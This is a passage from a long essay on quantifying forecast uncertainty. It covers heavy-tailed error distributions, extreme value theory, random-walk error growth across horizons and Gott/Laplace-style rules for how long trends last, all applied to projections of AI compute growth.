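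Excluding the 31 countries with an x above 10 makes the tail look much smaller. They are 19% of the 164 countries, whereas u = 3 implies about 2.5%. If the model is right that 16% of the 133 remaining countries were beyond x = 5, adding the 31 back doubles the share to 32%. Shlyakhter's 1994 article keeps only 114 countries under the same limit, which would raise the share to about 42%.

Excluding a projection error is easy to defend if a government falsified its census, because the error is weak evidence of how well the projection worked. Errors caused by migration are harder to exclude, because migration really changed the population. Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, says that such cases can be considered "the use of a wrong model". That is a fair description, but a forecaster estimating the chance of an extreme deviation needs to include the chance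 that the model is wrong. A war that moves a million people across a border can make a population projection wrong, just as a change of growth regime can make a trend line wrong.

The energy study excluded even more. Of the 182 sectors projected in 1983, 47 (about a quarter) had an x above 100, which should practically never happen with u = 3.4. The shares were similar for the 1985 and 1987 projections. Many of these misses may have been small in absolute terms. If the low and high scenarios for a sector are only 0.1% from the central projection, a miss of 10% gives x = 100. The values of x measure how badly the stated ranges performed, and a forecaster also needs the width of a range to tell whether an x means a factor of two or ten.

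Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested a much larger set of data without removing the outliers. He compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and tests in which several laboratories measure the same thing. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements by their combined uncertainty, which gives a ratio similar to x. The table compares three of his groups with the curve for u = 1, which Shlyakhter had fitted to physics data:

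| | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Shortcut with u = 1 | 2.1% | 0.05% |

The exponential curve fits well at five standard deviations, but at ten the real frequencies are between 7 and 20 times higher than it predicts. Student's t distributions, whose tails fall as a power of the distance, fitted Bailey's data far better than anything else he tried. He notes that the earlier studies that found exponential tails had all excluded some of the data, and that the largest had excluded the 20% that disagreed most.

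An averaging argument like Shlyakhter and Kammen's can also produce these tails if very large values of t are more common than they assume. Bailey suggests that such values might be more common because researchers can make only a few independent checks of whether their results are consistent, so a large error sometimes gets through. In one comparison of measurements of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31.

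The exponential tail is therefore better than the normal one, but it probably still understates the chance of very large deviations. But measurement errors may not be a good guide to errors in forecasts of growing totals, and nobody has done a comparable test with thousands of long-range projections.

### Reading the old ranges

Published scenarios rarely come with a probability, so Shlyakhter and Kammen assumed that the old ranges were 68% intervals, which makes half the width of each range one standard deviation. If the forecasters meant 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about half as large, which roughly doubles every x and raises u from 3 to nearly 7.

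For current forecasts, however, they assume that the published range is a 95% interval, to allow for the "(hopefully) improved reliability" of newer forecasts. The factor of 4.1 depends on that improvement. In the old projections, 5% of outcomes were more than about eight half-widths from the centre of the range. If new ranges are as unreliable as the old ones, the right multiplier for the published range is about 8, whatever probability one assigns to the range, as long as that probability is the same for old and new ranges.

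The choice of multiplier makes a large difference on a logarithmic scale. If a published range runs from half to double the forecast, multiplying its width by 4.1 gives a 95% range of a factor of 17 either way, and multiplying it by 8 gives a factor of about 260. Few people would believe the second range for any large total. Shlyakhter asks how to cut off the tails to avoid absurd conclusions, and suggests using constraints from outside the model. For a physical total such as chip production, these could include factory capacity and the time it takes to build more.

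A range based on realised errors does not need this inflation. The parameter u corrects for the gap between what forecasters said and what happened, and an empirical prediction interval already accounts for that gap. For example, the previous section used past errors to give a ten-year forecast of a $5 natural gas price a 95% range of $1.05 to $24. Inflating that range by 4.1 would stretch it to roughly one cent to $3,000.

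A much smaller correction is still justified, because a standard deviation calculated from a few errors is uncertain. Statisticians usually correct for this by using Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution. With 23 independent errors, the 95% range becomes about 6% wider. With three, which is closer to the number of non-overlapping ten-year periods in the energy record, it becomes 62% wider. To prevent double counting, Shlyakhter recommends applying a safety factor only after the standard analysis and stating it separately, so that others can remove it.

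### Why normal distributions can still score well

In the tests by Kaack and colleagues, a normal distribution with the standard deviation of past errors was the best choice for half of the 18 energy quantities. Shlyakhter and colleagues studied the same publication and rejected the normal distribution, but they were testing something different. Kaack and colleagues calculated each quantity's standard deviation from its own errors, while Shlyakhter and colleagues divided each sector's error by its published range and then pooled the sectors. Pooling can produce a long tail even if every sector's errors are perfectly normal. This would happen if the published range was about right for some sectors and ten times too narrow for others.

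When a quantity has many years of recorded forecast errors, those errors are a better guide to its ordinary uncertainty than the pooled distribution. A forecaster who has only a published range doesn't know whether that range is reliable, and the pooled distribution accounts for that.

Average scores also mostly reflect ordinary errors. As the example in the previous section showed, they barely distinguish a forecast that gives a tenfold miss a probability of 1% from one that gives it 0.1%. Comparing the two probabilities directly helps little without a very long record. A run of eleven independent forecasts without such a miss, as many as Kaack and colleagues had at their shortest horizons, is only 1.1 times as likely if the probability is 0.1% as if it is 1%. It would take about 250 such forecasts to raise that ratio to ten, but a single tenfold miss is ten times as likely if the probability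 is 1%.

### Extreme value theory

Hydrologists, insurers and engineers often need to estimate the probability of an event worse than any on record, such as a river flood higher than any before it. Extreme value theory lets them extend the tail of the data without knowing the whole distribution.

Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take a large number of independent draws from one distribution, keep only the largest, and repeat. If the maxima settle into a stable pattern after rescaling, the pattern must belong to a single family, the generalised extreme value distribution. This resembles the central limit theorem, which says that averages tend towards a normal distribution. The probability that the maximum is at most z is

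exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape, which controls the tail. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible value. If ξ is zero, the formula takes a limiting form whose tail falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power, and arbitrarily large values remain possible.

Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting ADIZ Violations* uses an extreme value distribution to estimate how many military aircraft might enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone on the busiest day of a month. It draws 5,000 random sets of 31 days from about a year of daily counts and records the highest count in each. No simulated month had a day with more than 40 violations, because the data contained no such day. The fitted distribution gave a month with such a day a probability of about 8%, and slightly older data did include one. For a month with a day of more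 than 80 violations, the estimate was 0.4%.

Keeping only the maximum of each month or year wastes data, since the second-worst day of a bad year may be worse than the worst day of a calm one. The peaks-over-threshold method uses every observation above a high threshold instead. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, explain that for a high enough threshold, the amounts by which observations exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is larger than y is

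(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The formula has the same shape parameter as the distribution of maxima, and raising the threshold changes σ but leaves ξ alone. This is why an analyst can estimate ξ from moderately extreme observations and use it for much more extreme ones. The extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ:

| Shape parameter ξ | Chance that an excess is larger than 5σ | Chance that it is larger than 10σ |
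|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 2.8% |

Shlyakhter's exponential tails and Bailey's power tails differ in this parameter. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, while the Student's t distributions that Bailey fitted have ξ = 0.36 for particle physics and 0.30 for medicine. It took tens of thousands of measurements to show the difference clearly.

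### Fifteen growth rates are not enough

A forecaster of AI investment or computing power might have fifteen yearly growth rates. Dividing them into three five-year blocks and keeping each block's maximum leaves three numbers from which to estimate three parameters. Keeping only the rates above a threshold that a fifth of the years exceed also leaves three observations.

Even fifteen observations above the threshold would be too few to estimate ξ precisely. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of excesses. If the estimate is 0.1 and n is 15, the standard error is 0.28, and a 95% range for ξ runs from about −0.46 to 0.66. With σ held fixed, the chance of an excess above 10σ could then be anything from zero to nearly 5%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take almost 500 excesses. Padoan and Rizzelli apply their methods to data such as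 thirty years of daily losses on the Dow Jones index. That is about 7,500 trading days, so even the worst 5% of days provide about 375 observations.

Rainfall records show how misleading short samples can be. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (Britto and Bean, 2026) reviews an analysis of 15,137 weather stations, each with at least 40 years of data. Single-station estimates of the shape parameter ξ ranged from −0.59 to 0.76. After adjusting for record length, the analysts concluded that 99% of the true values lay between about 0 and 0.23. Most of the spread in the estimates was therefore sampling noise, even though the shortest records were nearly three times as long as a fifteen-year series.

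Better estimation methods help only a little. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) simulated samples of 20 to 50 observations from known extreme value distributions and found that the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ was biased even though the assumed model was correct. In the 1980s, Hosking, Wallis and Wood developed an alternative for small samples, described in *Estimation of the Generalized Extreme-Value Distribution*. According to the summary of their results in the documentation for EnvStats, a statistics package, the alternative was more stable than maximum likelihood, but all three methods they compared estimated far-tail values very inaccurately in small samples, especially when the tail was heavy.

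Britto and Bean solve this with a strong prior. They estimate how much snow a roof might need to carry, often from short local records, so they restrict ξ to between −0.1 and 0.23, based on studies of rain and snow at thousands of other places. This works because a new weather station is very similar to the old ones. AI chips don't have thousands of comparable records, so a forecaster who picks a value of ξ is mostly stating an opinion about the tail. In that case, it is better to show the results for several values than to report one fitted number.

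### Dependence and changing trends

The theorem also assumes that observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Yearly growth rates often violate both assumptions. A company that orders many chips this year has usually planned purchases for next year too, and a component shortage can slow growth for several years.

For a forecast several years ahead, this persistence can matter more than the shape of the tail. Suppose a series has a trend of threefold growth per year, and its yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM. To end up at a tenth of its trend level after four years, it has to fall short by an average of 0.25 OOM a year, which means growing about 1.7-fold a year. If the years are independent and normal, the probability of a shortfall at least this large is 0.6%. If the first year's deviation repeats for the next three, the probability is 10.6%. A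 shortfall of 0.25 OOM is only 1.25 standard deviations in any single year, so a study of extreme years would miss this risk.

Statisticians can adapt the methods to some kinds of dependence. Padoan and Rizzelli extend their methods to linear time series, in which each value depends on earlier ones in a fixed way. Others let the parameters change. Britto and Bean describe a study of snowfall in the French Alps in which location, scale and shape all vary with global temperature. But this approach adds parameters to estimate and requires knowing what drives the change. Climate scientists have a long record of global temperature, while a forecaster of AI compute would need to know in advance which economic or technical variable will matter.

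A change in the trend can make the extrapolation wrong even for ordinary years. Suppose a series grows 1.6-fold a year for twelve years and then threefold a year for three. A peaks-over-threshold analysis treats the last three years as rare highs that occur in 20% of years, and predicts about one more in the next five. If the faster growth lasts, the series will grow about threefold in each of those five years.

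## How forecast error grows with the horizon

A forecast for ten years ahead needs a wider range than a forecast for next year. Forecasters often work out how much wider with a random walk with drift, a model that needs only a record of past yearly changes and no archive of old forecasts. In this model, the logarithm of a series changes each year by an average growth rate plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

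Here yₜ is the logarithm of the series in year t, μ is the average growth rate (the drift), and nₜ is that year's shock, which comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. A shock changes the level permanently. If a series that usually triples each year only doubles in one, the model forecasts that it will triple again from the lower level, without making up the loss.

### Accumulated shocks and a misjudged growth rate

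Suppose a forecaster estimates μ by averaging m past yearly changes, then extends the latest value h years ahead at that rate. The log error is h times the error in the estimated growth rate, plus the sum of the h yearly shocks over that period.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is easier to work with here because the variances of independent errors add up. The h future shocks have a variance of K² each, or hK² in total. The estimated growth rate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, which multiplies the error by h and its variance by h². Together:

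variance of the log error = K²(h + h²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead from five past changes, the sum in brackets is 5 + 25/5 = 10. With fifteen past changes it is 5 + 25/15 = 6.7. The table shows how large a typical miss (one standard deviation) would be if K were 0.15 OOM, or a factor of 1.4:

| Horizon in years | h + h²/m with m = 5 | Typical miss | h + h²/m with m = 15 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
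| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5-fold | 1.07 | 1.4-fold |
| 5 | 10 | 3.0-fold | 6.7 | 2.4-fold |
| 10 | 30 | 6.6-fold | 16.7 | 4.1-fold |
| 20 | 100 | 32-fold | 46.7 | 11-fold |

Ten more years of data hardly improve a forecast for next year, but they greatly improve a forecast for 20 years ahead. The two parts of the variance are equal when the horizon h equals the number of years of data m. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from misestimating the growth rate.

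The average of m yearly log changes is the last log value minus the first, divided by m, so the choice of the first year can matter a lot. For new compute, averaging the log changes for 2023, 2024 and 2025 gives 3.3-fold growth a year, and leaving out the sixfold growth of 2023 gives 2.5-fold. After four years, forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of 3.2.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes, so the errors follow a Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. Suppose the estimate of K is 0.15 OOM and the horizon is five years. A forecaster who knew both μ and K exactly would assign a 0.3% probability to a tenfold miss. The probability rises to about 2% if μ and K are estimated from fifteen past changes, and to about 10% if they are estimated from five. All three figures assume normally distributed shocks.

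### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on technology costs. They collected cost or price records for 66 products, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Average declines ranged from about 1% a year for carbon black to 57% a year for DNA sequencing.

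They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data up to that date. They started from every year with at least five earlier yearly changes in a technology's cost, averaged the latest five changes, and used that average to project the cost for each later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

To pool the errors, they divided each one by the K estimated from the same five changes and then by √(h + h²/5). If the model is right, the scaled errors all follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whether they are one-year errors for beer or fifteen-year errors for transistors.

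The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted pace, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to correlation between the shocks of neighbouring years. Some correlation is to be expected because many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes successive changes look alike. They added a term that carries part of each shock into the next year:

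yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is a fresh shock each year, and θ is the share of it that carries over to the next year. Setting θ = 0.63 matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons from 1 to 20 years. For the five-year forecast above, this raises the total from 10 to 16.3 with m = 5, and from 6.7 to 11.4 with m = 15.

With this correction, the pooled errors were statistically consistent with the predicted distribution. The researchers chose θ = 0.63 to match those errors, which makes the agreement less impressive, though it is still notable that a single value fit the errors at 20 horizons. Estimates from the cost records average only about 0.25, and the tests rejected that value. The individual series are too short to estimate θ well, which may explain the difference, but 0.63 may also reflect other problems, such as changes in the growth rate.

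The result is weaker evidence about extreme errors, because the tests, like the scores for the energy forecasts, mostly reflect ordinary errors. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails in the yearly shocks, and their simulations suggest that such tails would mostly enlarge errors at short horizons. Over many years the shocks partly average out, unlike errors in the estimated growth rate.

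The random walk also forecast better on average than a regression line through the logarithms of the costs, especially at short horizons. A regression line assumes that deviations from trend are temporary, so it forecasts a return to trend for a series that is below it. Economists use unit root tests to judge whether deviations are temporary or permanent, but most of the records are too short for these tests, so forecasting performance is the better evidence here.

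Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes. The price had fallen about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15 in natural logarithms, or 0.07 OOM. They gave about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Their formula puts the 2030 median at about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. The range 17 years ahead spans a factor of more than 50, even though solar modules are a fairly steady technology with three decades of data.

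More detailed models may not narrow such ranges much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this kind of extrapolation with Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production. When one method made a large error, the other usually made an error of similar size in the same direction. Agreement between the two methods therefore gives a forecaster little extra reason for confidence.

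### Why compute totals may be less predictable

Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs fell significantly over the full record, which a forecaster in the past could not have known. The 13 products they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year over the 20 years in the data. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled could also fail this test, and a study of extreme deviations needs to include such stalls.

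The collection was already selective, since the main criterion for including a product was that someone had published its costs. Products that fail early rarely leave a long price record. Farmer and Lafond checked that the results hold when they drop half the technologies at random, but a random half has the same selection bias as the full collection.

Most of the 53 technologies also have little in common with AI chips. Of the 53, 39 are classified as chemicals, a category that includes metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. Costs fell faster than about 12% a year for only five technologies: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

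These five had much larger shocks than the rest. Across all 53, K rises by 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement in natural logarithms. If this held for a total growing 2.5-fold a year, K would be about 0.31 OOM, twice the value in the table above, and a typical five-year miss with m = 5 would be nearly tenfold. This estimate is very rough because it applies a line fitted to costs to a total, and at a rate slightly beyond the fastest case in the data.

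The amount of compute that companies buy depends on both their spending and the price of compute. Knowledge of how to make chips is rarely lost, so costs seldom return to their level of five years earlier, but investors can withdraw money within a year. Spending growth is also limited by capital, power and factory capacity, which a random walk doesn't account for. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from an exponential trend more systematically than cost does. They note that the growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988, and that extrapolating nuclear production in 1980 would have produced a forecast that was far too optimistic.

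For AI compute, the formula is therefore most useful for showing how errors build up. The values of K and θ have to come from series more similar to AI compute.

### When the growth rate itself drifts

So far the true growth rate has been constant, and the forecaster's only problem has been to estimate it. Suppose instead that μ moves up or down by a random step each year, with a standard deviation of s. A step in the first forecast year affects growth in all h years, a step in the next year affects h − 1 of them, and so on. The steps add this much to the variance:

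s²(h² + (h − 1)² + … + 1), or about s²h³/3 for long horizons

If s is a third of K, the steps add only 0.11K² to the error variance one year ahead, while the shocks add K². A forecaster who checks only one-year forecasts would hardly notice the effect of the steps. Five years ahead, the steps add 6.1K² and the shocks add 5K². Ten years ahead, the steps add 43K² and the shocks add 10K².

Drift also makes old data less useful, because the average growth rate over the past fifteen years may be far from today's. In the same example, using fifteen past changes instead of five raises the total variance five years ahead from 19K² to 25K², whereas more data would reduce the variance if the growth rate were constant.

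This gives a way to check for drift. When Farmer and Lafond increased m from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as a constant growth rate implies. Drift as large as in the example is therefore unlikely for the costs they studied. (Sudden, lasting changes of rate need a different model, which a later section covers.)

### Evidence from economic growth

Economists have much longer records, but they still struggle to tell how persistent changes in growth rates are. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, describe this persistence with a parameter d. At d = 0, growth fluctuates around a fixed average, as in the basic random walk with drift. At d = 1, the growth rate itself follows a random walk. A negative d means the economy tends to make up for slumps with faster growth later.

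They give every d from −0.4 to 1 equal weight at the start and let the data adjust the weights. This produces a Bayesian range, which has the right coverage on average but can be too narrow for particular kinds of persistence. They therefore also compute a robust range, widened until it has at least the stated coverage for every kind of persistence they consider. The table shows 90% ranges for average US growth and inflation over the 25 years from 2014, in per cent a year:

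| | Fixed average (d = 0) | Bayesian range | Robust range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.9 to 3.0 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| Consumer prices | 1.4 to 5.7 | −1.8 to 6.5 | −2.6 to 6.8 |

The assumption matters most for inflation, which has had long periods of high and low rates. For output, it mainly affects the lower end. With growth of −0.3% a year, output per person would be 7% lower after 25 years, and with growth of 0.9% it would be about 25% higher.

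There are too few separate 25-year periods to test such ranges directly, so Müller and Watson used daily financial data. They used each 260-day sample to forecast the average over the next 130 days. For interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills, which drift a lot, the 90% range that assumes a fixed average contained only 24% of the outcomes, while the robust range contained 85%. For stock returns, which hardly drift, the fixed-average range contained 88%.

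*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* provides a more direct test, using long annual records of ten economic variables from many countries. It also finds that the best model depends on how persistent the variable is. A simple mean-reverting model gave fairly reliable forecast ranges 10 and 25 years ahead for variables that tend to return to an average, while a random walk worked reasonably well for the others.

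As the horizon lengthens, the forecast range for average growth can narrow while the range for the level widens. In Müller and Watson's Bayesian results, the 67% range for growth in output per person is 1.1% to 3.0% a year over 10 years and 1.5% to 2.4% over 75 years. But the top of the range implies output per person about 20% higher than the bottom does after 10 years, and nearly twice as high after 75. Comparing forecasts at different horizons therefore requires knowing whether each range describes average growth or the level.

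Long records can also make ranges too wide. Using data from 1901 to 1946, which include two world wars and the Great Depression, Müller and Watson computed a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for average yearly growth over the next 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%. With the much lower volatility of the post-war economy, the range would have been 1.3% to 2.4%, but nobody in 1946 could have known that volatility would fall so much.

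### A century of data leaves the drift uncertain

*An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses data on output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In its model, each country can move slowly towards a path parallel to a global trend, which closely follows the average of the rich countries before 2018. The trend's growth rate drifts, but it tends to return to a long-run average over a century or so.

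Pooling prevents some absurd forecasts. When the researchers applied the model to one country at a time, the median forecast was that South Korea would be more than six times as rich per person as the United States in 100 years. In the joint model's forecasts, countries that have grown very fast slow down. Extrapolating any young, fast-growing series without looking at what happened to other series creates a similar problem.

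For the global trend, the 67% range for average growth over the next 100 years is 0.9% to 2.7% a year, which means that output per person would grow somewhere between 2.5-fold and 15-fold. This range depends heavily on how much the growth rate can drift, and the data say almost nothing about that. The researchers' estimate of the drift after seeing the data is nearly the same as the prior they started with. Müller and colleagues show what happens when they change the prior:

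| Assumed size of the drift | 67% range for average growth over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| Baseline | 0.9% to 2.7% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 0.5% to 2.9% |

Even 118 years of data are not enough to determine how much the growth rate of the world economy drifts, so a decade of data on AI chips is too little to determine this for compute. A forecaster has to try several values for the drift, as with the shape parameter of a heavy tail.

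As with the energy forecasts, pooling many series didn't protect against errors the series shared. Using data up to 1977, Müller and colleagues forecast where each country would be relative to the global trend 20 years later. About a quarter of the countries should have ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted distributions, but 57% did. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were much better calibrated.

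The width of the range can also be based on expert judgement. Christensen (2015) combines experts' percentiles for average economic growth from 2010 to 2100. The combined distribution has a mean of 2.3% a year and a standard deviation of about 1.16 percentage points, so its 67% range is roughly 1.2% to 3.4%. The experts were somewhat more optimistic and a little less certain than Müller and colleagues, whose 67% range for the population-weighted average of all countries over the next 100 years is 1.1% to 3.0%.

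The similar widths are reassuring, but the two sources aren't independent, because the experts know the same economic history that the model uses. The experts' range may also be too narrow. One of Christensen's methods for combining the answers averages the experts' standard deviations, which leaves out their disagreement about the mean. If half of them expected 1.8% and half 2.8%, for example, including the disagreement would raise the standard deviation from 1.16 to 1.26 points.

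A standard deviation of 1.16 percentage points in average annual growth over 90 years corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in the final level of output. A forecast for a series with yearly shocks of 0.15 OOM, with the trend estimated from five past changes, reaches about the same uncertainty in five years.

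## How long a trend is likely to last

The random-walk formulas cover growth rates that stay constant or drift in small steps. They leave out the chance that a trend ends, for example because investors lose interest or a technology reaches its limits. The simplest estimate of that chance uses only the trend's age. If a trend has lasted T years, the probability that it lasts at least t more is

T / (T + t)

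A ten-year-old trend therefore has a 67% chance of lasting five more years, a 50% chance of lasting ten more and a 10% chance of lasting 90 more.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued for this rule in 1993. He assumed that an observer sees something at a random moment in its lifetime, so the fraction f of that lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the thing has lasted for a time T so far, its total lifetime is T/f. It will last at least a further time t if f is at most T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t) because f is uniform. Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The rule gives a 29% chance that the wall would stand for at least another 20 years, and it fell in 1989.

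The same idea is known as the Lindy effect, after a New York restaurant popular with comedians. According to the Lindy effect, a book that has been in print for 40 years will probably stay in print for about another 40.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) applies the rule to AI. Most people date the "scaling era", in which developers improve models largely by using more computing power, from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. Under the rule, it has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 2/9 chance (22%) of ending sooner. Alexander adds that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long lifetimes.

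### The link to Laplace's rule

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains Laplace's solution. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of a sunrise, and assumed that every value of that probability was equally likely before any observations. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

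For a trend, each year is a trial that the trend either survives or doesn't. The probability of surviving n more years is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + n + 1)

Under Laplace's rule with yearly trials, a seven-year-old trend has an 8/12, or 67%, chance of lasting four more years, compared with 7/11, or 64%, under Gott's rule. With monthly trials, Laplace's rule gives 85/133, or 63.9%. As the trials get shorter, the probability approaches Gott's T/(T + t), where T is the trend's age and t is the additional time. Laplace's rule assumes a constant but unknown risk that the trend will end, rather than an observer who arrives at a random time.

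Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil have proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which works in continuous time and so doesn't depend on the length of a trial. This also makes it easy to include earlier breaks. If a series has had k breaks in T years, and all break rates were equally likely at the start, the probability of no break in the next t years is (T/(T + t)) raised to the power k + 1. One break in 16 years gives a 64% chance of four years without another, whenever that break happened. If it happened three years ago, a forecaster who counts only the time since then gets 43%.

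### Adding some prior knowledge

Laplace's rule gives implausible results for anything new. Davidson wanted to estimate when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He dates the start of the effort to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year figure to 99%. The rule also gives implausibly low chances that young trends will continue. Under T/(T + t), a trend that is one month old has only an 8% chance of lasting another year.

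Davidson's semi-informative priors generalise Laplace's rule by making four inputs adjustable: the start date, the definition of a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and a number of "virtual successes" that controls how fast the estimate changes with experience. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial has a probability of

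1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of v, the number of virtual successes. If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/100, then 100 failures lower the probability for the next trial to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

The framework works for trends if "success" means the trend ends. With one virtual success, the product cancels again, and a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of (T + N − 1)/(T + N − 1 + t) of lasting t more. The prior adds N − 1 years to the trend's age. Someone who thinks trends of this kind have a 10% chance of ending in their first year would treat a seven-year-old trend as if it were 16 years old, which raises its chance of lasting four more years from 64% to 80%.

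The difficulty is choosing the first-trial probability, which changed Davidson's results more than any other input. He looked at four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build, and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 a year for AGI, though he considers the arguments from all four fairly weak. A forecaster of AI compute would need a similar reference class of past growth trends, including short-lived ones that few people remember.

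The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When a trial was one year, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate was 8% when a trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the most compute used for a single AI system. He expected both inputs to grow quickly, so the coming years would contain many trials.

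A trial can also be a fixed amount of growth instead of a percentage increase, which makes a much bigger difference in a fast-growing series. If the total number of chips ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 39 times as large in four years. If each chip carries the same unknown risk of ending the trend, the chance of getting that far is 1/39, or less than 3%. Fixed amounts make some sense if the danger is running out of something finite, but calendar years make more sense if the danger comes from recessions, wars or elections. As long as growth is exponential, percentage increases happen at a steady pace, so they give the same result as years.

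### Testing the premises

The argument for T/(T + t) assumes that the forecaster knows when the process began, observes it at a random moment, knows nothing else about it, and has no reason to expect lifetimes to follow any distribution other than a particular Pareto distribution.

Forecasters are rarely completely ignorant about a trend. Epidemiologists can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible. A quantity that doubles every year and is already at 1% of its maximum can't keep doubling for more than 6.6 years. Yet if that trend is 20 years old, the rule gives it a 74% chance of lasting seven more. AI is an intermediate case, as Alexander points out. Forecasters know a lot about the cost of data centres, but much less about why larger models perform better or how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

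To explain the random moment, Alexander imagines walking past a geyser with a sign stating when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. But people usually notice a trend only after it has lasted for some time, and they ask whether it is ending when the latest numbers look odd. If nobody pays attention to a trend until it is three years old, the random moment falls somewhere after year three, so only the years since then count. A seven-year-old trend's chance of lasting four more years then drops from 64% to 4/8, or 50%.

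The start date is often a matter of opinion, and it can change the answer a lot:

| Assumed start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Lasts 2 more years | Lasts 4 more years | Lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| 2019 | 7 | 78% | 64% | 41% |
| 2010 | 16 | 89% | 80% | 62% |

All three start dates are defensible for AI. Deep learning took off around 2010, the scaling era began around 2019, and new compute has grown at its present rate for only about three years. The right choice depends on what counts as the trend. "AI models keep getting more capable" is a much older trend than "new compute grows 2.5-fold a year", and harder to break.

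The Pareto premise is the least visible of the four. The rule holds if the probability that a trend lasts more than L years is proportional to 1/L. If the probability were proportional to 1/L², a seven-year-old trend would have a 40% chance of lasting four more years, and if it were proportional to 1/√L, the chance would be 80%. If the yearly risk of ending were constant and known, a trend's age would not affect how much longer it was likely to last. If trends had a typical lifetime, as humans do, old trends would be closer to their end than young ones, just as an 80-year-old has far less than a 50% chance of reaching 160. Alexander uses the Pareto distribution for his 22%, but admits he doesn't know what it would mean for AI.

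### Forecasts of flattening that came too early

Every exponential trend must slow down eventually, often in an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Alexander collects cases in which forecasters predicted the levelling off much too soon. For countries with falling birth rates, successive United Nations projections showed the decline levelling off shortly after the projection date, while the actual rates kept falling. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly and wrongly projected that yearly solar installations would level off. If installations grow by 30% a year, a flat projection is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years. The US energy outlooks also underestimated solar generation.

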